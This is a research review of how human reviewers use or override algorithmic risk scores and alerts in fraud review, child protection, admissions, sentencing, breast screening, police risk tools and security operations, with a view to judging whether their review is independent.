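The most realistic experiment on fraud review used real purchases and professional analysts, but only three analysts took part. Amarasinghe and colleagues had them review 500 purchases with the transaction data alone and another 500 with the merchant's fraud score as well. The score cut the average review time from 79 seconds to 51 and raised accuracy from 77% to 82%.

The whole improvement came from refusing fewer honest customers. At the rates Amarasinghe and colleagues report, analysts reviewing 1,000 purchases, 150 of them fraudulent, would wrongly refuse 159 customers without the score and 102 with it. They would catch about half of the frauds either way (73 without the score and 74 with it). The merchant's estimated loss from wrong decisions did not fall significantly.

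Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts. That would explain why the score saved the analysts time without helping them find more fraud. It would also mean that the analysts and the model tend to miss the same frauds, although the experiment did not measure whether their errors were correlated.

With the score, analysts also escalated fewer purchases for a more thorough check (2.2%, compared with 5.9% without it). They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score and 12% without it. Escalation is the step most likely to add evidence that the model lacked. A merchant who looked only at speed and accuracy would see an improvement and miss the drop in escalations.

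Showing the analysts which features had raised or lowered the score slowed them down and did not improve their decisions. They did about as well when the explanation listed features picked at random, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp. They recognised that these explanations were poor, but did not escalate more cases because of them.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, by contrast, the score had made the same three analysts less accurate. That earlier experiment used an artificial set in which half of the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could not escalate. The different mix alone doesn't explain the reversal. If the analysts had caught fraud and refused honest customers at the same rates as in the later experiment, their accuracy on the half-fraudulent set would have been 65% without the score and 69% with it. They must have judged the cases differently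 in the earlier experiment, perhaps because they expected fraud to be rarer than it was.

Neither result necessarily applies to fraud teams in general. In the later experiment, the analysts always worked without the score first and then with it, so practice may explain some of the gain. Most of the purchases also came from the middle band of scores, where the model's predictions were uncertain. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong scores, so the experiment can't show how often an analyst would follow a confident score that was badly wrong.

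### Professionals, students and volunteers

The experiments on phishing, baggage, fingerprints and fraud used professionals, but the face-matching experiments used volunteers. Using volunteers may be less of a limitation for routine identity checks. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers matched faces no better on average than untrained people, though specialist facial examiners do considerably better. Police who use face recognition are not necessarily specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

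In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 31 students and 30 certified airport screeners to find guns and knives in X-ray images. Half of each group could use software that was right 75% of the time. The software improved the students' performance but not the screeners'. Yet the screeners agreed with it more often than the students did, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not.

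Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners used the software to confirm what they already thought. But the difference may have nothing to do with the software's influence, because the researchers measured how often people's answers matched the software's. A more accurate person will match a mostly accurate system more often, even without looking at it. The software raised an alarm every time there was a weapon, so agreeing with it when it raised no alarm meant correctly clearing a harmless bag. With about 15 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit to the screeners.

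More years in the job do not reliably make people better at checking software. In the airport study that compared automatic inspection with screeners' own decisions, screeners with less than a year's experience gained substantially from the explosives detector. Among Bono's analysts, those with a year or less in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others, which Bono attributes to junior staff sorting such emails every day. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. Recent practice at the specific task may help reviewers more than seniority does, but none of these experiments varied the amount of practice.

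## Field trials and natural experiments

Most participants in the experiments described so far knew that their mistakes would hurt nobody. Reviewers on the job have backlogs and managers, and sometimes their mistakes could harm a child or patient. These conditions could make reviewers more careful or more deferential to the alert or score, and only studies of real decisions can show which.

Field studies of whether reviewers judge independently are hard to set up, because researchers can't knowingly show a false score to someone who is deciding whether to check on a child. Some researchers instead hide the score on randomly chosen cases, or choose at random between two equally good scores. Others use a natural experiment, in which an outside event such as a software fault or a new law changes what reviewers see. Natural experiments provide weaker evidence, because the affected cases may differ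 from the rest in ways nobody recorded.

### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial at the child protection agency of a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers go through the latest reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They choose to investigate in about 30% of cases. A model gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will remove them from home within two years. Grimon and Mills randomly chose the households for which teams could look up the score. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

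The model used the family's past records but not the new report. Somebody read the report aloud to the team before anyone looked up the score, and looking up the score was optional. Teams noted the score in 73% of the cases where it was available, so they consulted it at least that often.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The rare visits that doctors explicitly attributed to maltreatment did not clearly change, nor did later reports and removals. Access to the score therefore probably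 benefited children, but this is not certain.

Access to the score changed which families the teams chose to investigate, but the teams did not get this result by following the score. They investigated children with high and low scores at about the same rate, whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate more families overall. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on 11% of the children in the cases they received when the team had access to the score, and on 6% when the team did not.

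When teams could not see the score, the children with the maximum score of 20 whom they chose not to investigate later came to much more harm than average (nearly 0.6 standard deviations). When teams could see it, the children they left alone came to only slightly more harm than average (0.1 standard deviations). Teams still turned down some of these cases, but they seem to have become better at picking the safe ones. This comparison rests on few children.

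Access to the score therefore changed decisions, but it did not bring them closer to the model's ranking. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new in the report. Almost all of the improvement came from complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. Alternatively, seeing any number may have reminded teams to consider the family's history, in which case a wrong score might have worked nearly as well. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out, and they did not test it by planting wrong scores.

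They also asked whether the agency would have done better without the teams, by investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. State law ruled out a real test, so they estimated the result from the cases where teams had worked without the score. They made assumptions that favoured the model, such as that children outside that 30% would have come to no extra harm from not being investigated. The teams with the score still did slightly better at realistic values for the benefit of an investigation, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the model work better together than either does alone. Their evidence is much stronger for the comparison with people alone than for the comparison with the model alone.

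### Two scores for one applicant

The Colorado trial varied whether reviewers saw a score, while a university admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues varied which score reviewers saw. Lee and colleagues devised the measure of algorithmic sensitivity for this experiment. Two models were trained on the university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit an applicant. Each of the 19,545 applications came with a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random.

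The models disagreed on 14,305 applications, by about two points on average. The university admitted 4.4% of these applicants when admissions officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, as one would expect if officers were relying on the score. Among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, showing officers the higher score did not measurably raise the admission rate either.

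Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. So few applicants get in that an extra percentage point would raise their chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers did not copy the score, but it does not rule out an influence that would matter to an applicant near the borderline.

In both groups, the admission rate rose steadily with the displayed score, but most of this agreement must have come from something other than officers relying on the score. The models had learned to imitate the university's earlier decisions, so their scores would tend to match officers' decisions even if nobody looked at them. Someone who saw only this pattern could therefore overestimate how much officers relied on the score.

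Several features of the job may have limited the score's influence. Officers read recommendation letters, which the models did not use. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, and no score led to automatic admission or rejection. But Lee and colleagues did not vary these features, and they warn that their result does not show that officers were overseeing the models. Officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same result, and would have caught its errors only by accident.

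### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided some evidence of what reviewers do when a score is plainly wrong, which neither trial shows. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report of suspected child maltreatment a score from 1 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which a caseworker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate before running the tool. A supervisor then sees the score and makes the final decision. Only a supervisor could decide against investigating the highest-risk cases, which carried a "mandatory" flag.

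For more than a year, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed a mandatory flag, compared with 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

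The investigations suggest that workers were right to look past the low scores. In the same 11-to-15 band, the county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers could still consult the caller's account and the correct records. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well.

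The fault did not affect cases at random, however. In a longer paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*), the same researchers reanalysed it and found that details of the case partly predicted which scores would be wrong. Families whose displayed scores were too low were also more likely to need services than other families with the same correct score. Workers may therefore have responded to obvious danger without noticing anything odd about the score. That would still be independent review in the full sense, but the errors may have been easy to overcome. Many were also small. Of the cases that should have carried a mandatory flag, only about 10% displayed a score that was wrong by more than five points.

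Mistaken flags may have influenced workers more than the 57% figure suggests. That figure is lower than the 66% for all flagged cases, but most of those were correctly flagged and so more dangerous. Fogliato and colleagues compared the mistakenly flagged cases with similar cases that had no flag. Workers seemed more likely to investigate the flagged ones, even though these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 mistakenly flagged cases, so this is only a hint of automation bias.

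If the hint is right, it reverses the pattern among mammogram readers and security analysts, who were misled more by wrong all-clears than by wrong alarms. This may be because a hotline worker who sees a low score has just heard someone describe a child in trouble, while a radiologist looking at an unmarked scan has no particular reason to suspect cancer. Hotline workers also needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, which gave them a reason to comply even when they doubted it.

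### The racial gap in Allegheny

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every case that scored 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of the Black children in the reports and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the score, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. They investigated some cases that scored below 15 and did not investigate some that scored 15 or more, for children of both races, so they were not simply correcting for race.

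The workers' decisions produced a narrower gap than the rule would have, but the county never used the rule. In the year and a half before the county adopted the tool, the gap was about 11 points, so most of the improvement that Cheng and colleagues measured came from workers deciding much as they had before. A narrower gap is also poor evidence of careful review, because deciding by coin toss would eliminate the gap.

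The workers were slightly less accurate than the rule. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or the county removed the child from home within two years, and counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this standard, the workers were right 46.5% of the time and the rule would have been right 51.0%. The standard favours the tool, which was trained to predict reports and removals, while workers said they were judging whether a child was safe now. Nobody knows exactly how the rule would have performed, because an investigation can also change whether a removal happens.

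Researchers disagree about whether the tool itself narrowed the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in its own review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), cites work by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the gap among the highest-risk cases fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Rittenhouse and colleagues made a better comparison because they accounted for changes in the gap among reports the tool did not cover. They also studied a later version of the tool, which may explain part of the disagreement.

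Staff can override a score for reasons unrelated to the case. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an undated manuscript about a child welfare agency in the north-eastern United States, reports that decisions departed from a similar score 36% of the time. Departures were most common when the agency was very busy or very quiet. Staff investigated more low-scoring cases when it was quiet and turned down more high-scoring ones when it was busy. This may be a sensible way to manage a limited number of investigators, but it means an auditor can't take every override as a sign that someone weighed the evidence.

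### Bail and sentencing

American judges have used risk scores for longer than most reviewers have, with less encouraging results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, partly because judges often override them.

Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates the risk of releasing someone before trial. According to Lee and colleagues, providing the score had little overall effect on decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. Grimon and Mills point out that the study involved only one judge. Its results are therefore weak evidence about other judges, some of whom might have followed the score closely or ignored it.

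Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores influenced sentences for serious crimes in Virginia. As Lee and colleagues summarise the study, people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as the designers had expected.

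The leniency towards young people shows that an override can make predictions worse without being a mistake. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may consider them less to blame and give a shorter sentence for that reason, while fully accepting the risk score.

Overrides widened racial disparities in Kentucky, where a reform set a recommended bail decision based on each defendant's score. Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the gap further. Cheng and colleagues report that bail decisions ended up more racially unequal than both the recommendations and the judges' own decisions before the reform.

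The Kentucky judges had the authority to disagree and used it. On the measures of influence and authority, their review would look more independent than that of someone who always accepted the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish two kinds of factors that can influence a judge but that the software cannot record. Some, such as signs of remorse, are informative. Others, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness, have little or nothing to do with risk. An override may rest on either kind, and a count of overrides does not show which. Comparing defendants with similar records also cannot completely rule out that judges had good reasons which nobody wrote down.

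Bushway and colleagues studied a natural experiment in Maryland much like the fault in Allegheny, except that people had made the errors, by miscalculating recommended sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly high. The hotline workers in Allegheny, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. Reviewers may check hardest for the mistake they would most regret, which for a judge could be an unjustly long sentence and for a hotline worker a child left in danger. If so, an organisation that tests its reviewers with only one kind of error could badly misjudge them.

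### Live breast screening

The largest field studies of AI review come from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to the AI-supported arrangement described in the first section. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. In the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

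PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered about 460,000 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. They chose when to use it, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups of women.

These are good results for patients, but they do not show that the radiologists' review was independent. Radiologists who accepted every result from an accurate enough AI would have produced the same figures. In MASAI, the AI was also used to choose which mammograms got a second reader, so some of the benefit may have come from giving second readings to the women more likely to have cancer.

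Cancers that appear between screening rounds are more informative, because the AI and the radiologist both missed many of them. Their rate is a rough measure of how often both checks fail, since some grew too quickly for anyone to have seen them at screening. But a low rate can result from two independent checks or from an excellent AI with a passive reader. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught, and how many they would have caught without the AI.

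In PRAIM, radiologists found 204 cancers by accepting the AI's alerts on mammograms they had first judged unsuspicious. They also found 20 cancers in women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, so they sometimes overruled the tag correctly. These figures don't show how many cancers they missed because of the tag. The Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues avoided this problem because the ordinary readers had finished before anyone saw the AI's marks, but most screening programmes would adopt AI partly to avoid paying for that much reading.

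### What the favourable cases share

In three of these settings, reviewers used or could see a score but did not simply copy it, and their procedures differed more than one might expect.

| | Colorado child protection | University admissions | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the model lacked | The new report | Recommendation letters | The caller's account |
| Discussion among reviewers | A team discussed every case | Not tested | A caseworker and a supervisor, often with colleagues |
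| Choice about seeing the score | Yes | No | No |
| Score set a default decision | No | No | Yes, for the highest scores |

Of these features, extra information is the only one that all three clearly had. This fits the theory that reviewers add most when they bring evidence the software has not used. But extra information can't be enough by itself, since judges in Kentucky also knew things that the score did not include.

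Discussion may have helped in the Colorado trial, but every team discussed every case, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of discussion. Grimon and Mills compared larger teams with smaller ones and found no clear difference in harm to children, but no one in the trial decided alone, so they could not compare teams with individuals.

Voluntary use and the lack of a default look less important, because in Allegheny use was mandatory and there was a default. The county has since extended its defaults. According to its 2024 review, the system now preselects an investigation for most cases scoring 18 to 20, and no investigation for those scoring 12 or less if every child is at least seven. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. In the first two years, they declined to investigate 21% of the children with mandatory flags, according to Cheng and colleagues. Defaults evidently do not prevent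 disagreement, although the 41 mistaken flags suggest that they may discourage it.

### From hotlines to alert queues

In the most encouraging result from Allegheny, workers investigated dangerous cases despite scores that were too low. They could because every caller reached a person, whatever the score. Fraud and security analysts rarely have the chance to catch such errors, because most low-scoring cases never reach them. The result is more relevant to hospitals and benefit offices where staff still look at every case.

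Time is another obstacle. Screeners handled an average of 2.85 calls a day, according to the manuscript on workload, while security analysts may have one to five minutes for each alert. In Colorado, about a quarter of team discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. A 15-minute discussion among five people takes 75 minutes of staff time. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 alerts a day would take 1,250 staff hours, the work of about 156 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A security team could hold such discussions for a handful of serious alerts but not for the whole queue.

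Harmful cases are also rarer in most alert queues than in the child protection studies. The Colorado teams investigated about 30% of reports and the Allegheny workers more than half, so they were used to seeing cases that needed action. None of these studies tested how well reviewers do when harmful cases are as rare as the targets in Wolfe's laboratory study.

The conversation with someone who knows about the case is the part of the hotline procedure that would transfer most easily. A fraud analyst can call a customer, and a security analyst can ask an employee whether they logged in from abroad at three in the morning. Such a call takes longer than reading a screen, so an organisation would have to choose which alerts get one. If it chooses by the software's score, the cases that the software underrates will again be left out.

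## Work records, interviews and observation

Few organisations have run a trial of their reviewers, but many keep records of the reviewers' decisions. These records cover years of ordinary work, with no planted errors. They rarely include the right answer to each case, so an override rate calculated from them counts correct and incorrect overrides together.

### Risk scores that officials rarely change

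Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has reported domestic violence is to be attacked again. Women with higher risk levels get more protection. Police keep the level that the software assigns 95% of the time, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. The figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police behaviour had hardly changed or the officials were repeating the old number.

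Eticas also describes the figure as 95% of officers choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim. If police change 5% of scores, every officer may be changing one in 20, or a few officers may be changing many while the rest never change any. In the second case, most women would have a reviewer who never changes a score.

The 5% may also be mostly increases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk. According to The Star, 14% of the women the software rated low risk reported being harmed again, or 140 in every 1,000. If officers raised 5% of those ratings, they could have given extra protection to at most 50 of the 140. But some harm is expected even among women correctly rated low risk, and the officers may have had no sign that these women were in more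 danger than the others.

People who know the system disagree about why officers keep its scores. Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long worked on VioGén, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgements. Officers would usually agree with the score under either explanation. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload rises. This would help to decide between the explanations, because the software is no more accurate on busy days, so any extra agreement then would have to come from lack of time.

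Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. About 750 staff work with it every day, and about 100 of them are "validators", who check the risk level against the information their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a justice department official says that the validators' level matches the tool's "in 95% of cases, if not more". The official gave this figure as an estimate in an interview, and it is not a count from the logs.

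The tool's error rates make that agreement look less reassuring. According to a 2014 official report, the tool rated 77% of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. An outside researcher found in the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These three figures are consistent only if about 11% of inmates reoffended.

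Among 1,000 inmates, then, about 109 would reoffend, and the tool would rate 25 of them as low risk. It would rate 383 of the other 891 as medium or high risk. Read as yes-or-no forecasts, 408 of the 1,000 ratings would be wrong. Validators who change 50 ratings can correct at most 50 of these errors. Although a medium rating is not really a forecast that someone will reoffend, and the prisons have updated the tool since 2014, validators who agree with such a tool 95% of the time must share most of its mistakes.

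Staff who use RisCanvi do not describe themselves as deferring to it. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups that included such staff. The staff did not want a fully automated system, but they valued the tool for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases. This is compatible with 95% agreement, because people who form their own view and then check it against the tool will often find that the two match.

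### Overrides that leave no record

Poland's job centres formerly used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The rules made it difficult to change someone's profile afterwards. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It found that counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 100.

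The counsellors, who seem to have deferred almost completely to the software, had also supplied the answers it used to calculate the profile. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they interviewed each person and then picked from a fixed set of answers on screen. The ministry advised them not to show the person the questions or the possible answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers.

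A counsellor who thought someone needed training could therefore choose the answers most likely to produce a profile that allowed it. The log would record this as agreement with the software, although the counsellor had in effect made the decision. It would also record agreement if a counsellor entered the answers faithfully, disliked the result and left it alone because changing it was too much trouble. The same problem affects RisCanvi, because prison staff rate the items that go into it. To find hidden overrides, an auditor could look for answers that staff entered, deleted and entered again before accepting a result.

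### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

The usual complaint about clinical alerts is that doctors dismiss them. Prescribing software warns a doctor when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

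Many of these overrides are reasonable. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, or may have ordered blood tests to watch for the interaction. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. That works out to about 28 appropriate overrides and 25 inappropriate ones for every 100 alerts.

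Even these figures do not show that the doctors were telling good warnings from bad ones. A doctor who clicks past a warning unread can still be right if the drug combination happens to be safe. If about half of all the alerts were unnecessary, doctors who dismissed them at random would be right about half of the time. To rule this out, researchers would also have to check whether fewer of the accepted alerts were unnecessary.

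Spanish police keep nearly all of their software's scores, while doctors dismiss half or more of their software's warnings. This doesn't necessarily mean the doctors are more independent, because staff in both jobs mostly choose the option that lets them get on with their work. For an officer, that means leaving the score as it is, and for a doctor, it means dismissing the warning to finish the prescription. If convenience explains much of the difference, screen design may affect the override rate as much as the reviewer's opinion of the software does.

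### Caseworkers' conversations

Logs record decisions without the reasoning that led to them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is based on video of teams at work, which the child protection agency in Douglas County, Colorado, filmed for the researchers. They transcribed 41 meetings, in which the teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Some teams could see a score, like the one in the trial by Grimon and Mills, that predicted removal from home on a scale from 1 to 20. The agency told these teams to look up the score only after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view.

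The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. They typically took three minutes to go through the family's records, four and a half to read the new report and nearly three for the first discussion. Most of the reports they settled in under five minutes were clear-cut.

When the score matched the team's view, someone would remark that it "makes sense" and they would move on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. If the team and the score were both wrong about a child, their agreement would therefore end a discussion that needed to continue.

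Teams had little use for mid-range scores. One team was still undecided after a long discussion and then saw that the score was 8, which a caseworker said was "probably about how we're feeling". Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home. The rate was less than 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have used these rates to set their own thresholds, but none of them discussed the rates.

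This limits what a score can add. Reviewers most need help with doubtful cases, but in Douglas County a middling score did not help them choose between two options. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason such tools have had modest effects in trials.

The teams talked most about scores that contradicted their decisions. They usually looked for reasons the software was wrong, some better than others, and kept their decisions. One team took no further action on a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

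| What caseworkers said about a score | How sound the objection was |
|---|---|
| It took no account of the new report | Correct, because the model used only past records |
| It reflected a parent's criminal record | Wrong, because the model did not use criminal records |
| It gave too much weight to alcohol abuse | A guess, because staff did not know the weights |
| The family already had a social worker | A good reason not to open a second case, whatever the score |

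The mistake about criminal records matters because the teams read those records themselves. A team that attributes a high score to a conviction it has already considered will assume the score adds nothing new, when it actually rests on other evidence. This is the reverse of double counting, but both errors happen because reviewers don't know what went into the score. All the reviewers had attended a three-hour training course, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

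Teams changed their decision because of the score in only two cases. Both scores were high (16 and 20), and both teams went from taking no action to following up the concern. In another meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score". A team can therefore feel pressure from a manager to follow a score even when no one in the meeting finds it persuasive.

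Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions, which they take as further evidence that scores seldom changed anyone's mind. But the margin of error is wide. A report with a score of 20 could have had about three times the odds of being investigated as one with a score of 1, or much lower odds. An association would not have proved influence either, because dangerous cases tend to get both high scores and investigations.

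Transcripts capture only what people say aloud, so they would not show that a score had reassured a hesitant caseworker who didn't mention it. Teams who knew that researchers were filming may also have made a point of giving reasons. The meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool, when staff had had little time to learn to trust it or to stop looking at it.

An agency's rules can matter more than its staff's attitudes. *The Goldilocks Problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) compared child protection in two US states that used risk scores. In one state, the score in effect decided the case, and workers who disagreed with it had little authority to act on their own judgment. In the other, workers had that authority and largely ignored the score, so the state was paying for a tool that didn't give them information they wanted. Workers in the two states are unlikely to have differed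 enough in automation bias to explain this contrast.

### An audit of police face searches

An auditor can also check whether the review took place at all. On 17 November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation published a report on how the city's police use face recognition. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, investigators found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, although the police largely complied with a city law requiring them to publish their surveillance policies. The police department said it was reviewing the report.

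According to some accounts, about a third of one group of searches went ahead without a supervisor's review that the policy required, but the accounts conflict. Candelario (2026), in *Facial Recognition Systems*, attributed all of the roughly 26,000 searches in 2025 to the department's Intelligence Division. Five days later, Candelario (2026), in *Biometrics*, attributed the searches to the Facial Identification Section and the missing reviews to the Intelligence Division. Both articles appeared on the website of a company that sells face comparison software. Until the unit and the total are clear, nobody can calculate how many searches lacked the required review.

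What the figure means also depends on which searches needed review. As Candelario describes the rule, detectives should receive a match only after a second examiner has checked it and a supervisor has approved it. A search that finds nobody produces no match to approve. Suppose 100 of 300 searches produce a match, and 100 of the 300 have no review on file. The unreviewed searches could include every match or none.

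A count of searches has the same weakness. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reported that 3,813 images, from sources such as crime scenes and security cameras, were searched against the faces in the UK's national police database. That count measures how much the police use the software. To judge the human review, an auditor would also need to know how many searches returned a candidate, how many candidates the examiners rejected, and how many of the candidates they passed on were the wrong person.

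Even with a complete set of signatures, an auditor could not tell whether supervisors had compared the two faces carefully or only glanced at the top of the form. If the system records whether a supervisor opened the images, and for how long, the auditor can at least identify approvals that could not have involved any comparison.

### Security analysts

Analysts often describe nearly all their alerts as false. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who worked in security operations centres and found that "false" covered two kinds of alert. Some were mistakes by the software. Many others were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the software correctly detected activity that turned out to be legitimate, such as an administrator running a program that attackers also use.

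An analyst who closes such an alert may be doing what a second check should do. The software detected the program, and the analyst knows who was running it and why. But the log would look the same if the analyst had dismissed the alert without reading it. After closing 50 alerts about the same administrator, an analyst may also assume the usual explanation and close the next one without checking, and would then miss an attacker who had stolen the administrator's password.

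*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain raw technical records, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve the wording of their reports. They seldom asked it to decide whether something was an attack, and the researchers conclude that analysts kept that decision for themselves.

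The analysts kept the final decision, but the model could still influence it. If an analyst doesn't understand a command and the model describes it as routine maintenance, the analyst will probably close the alert, relying on the model's reading of the evidence. An analyst who already knows what the command does could notice a wrong explanation, but has less reason to ask the model for an explanation. The questions alone do not show how often the model's explanations were wrong or whether analysts checked them elsewhere.

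Interviews can't settle this either, because analysts may not know what swayed them. In the field study described in the first section, security staff usually judged real alarms correctly but could seldom justify their answers. If people can't explain a decision they have just made, their general account of how they use the software is even weaker evidence. Interviews are more reliable about things analysts can observe directly, such as how many alerts they get and what happens to someone who falls behind.

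## Documented cases of review that failed

When a review goes badly wrong, a lawsuit or public inquiry may reconstruct what the reviewer saw and did in much more detail than logs or interviews usually provide. This has happened, at least in part, with police in Florida, tax officials in the Netherlands, benefit staff in Michigan, doctors at an American insurer and security staff in a Maryland school district. Some of the evidence comes from official reviews. The rest comes from plaintiffs or journalists, and the organisations dispute parts of it.

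### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Dillon sued in June 2026. The fullest account of the investigation is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that represents Dillon. Its claims about what the police did wrong are allegations.

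An officer had used a phone to photograph a screen showing the restaurant's security footage. In the photographs, the suspect's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the suspect's image through face recognition software, apparently using these photographs, and emailed the result to the investigating officer. The officer recorded it in notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

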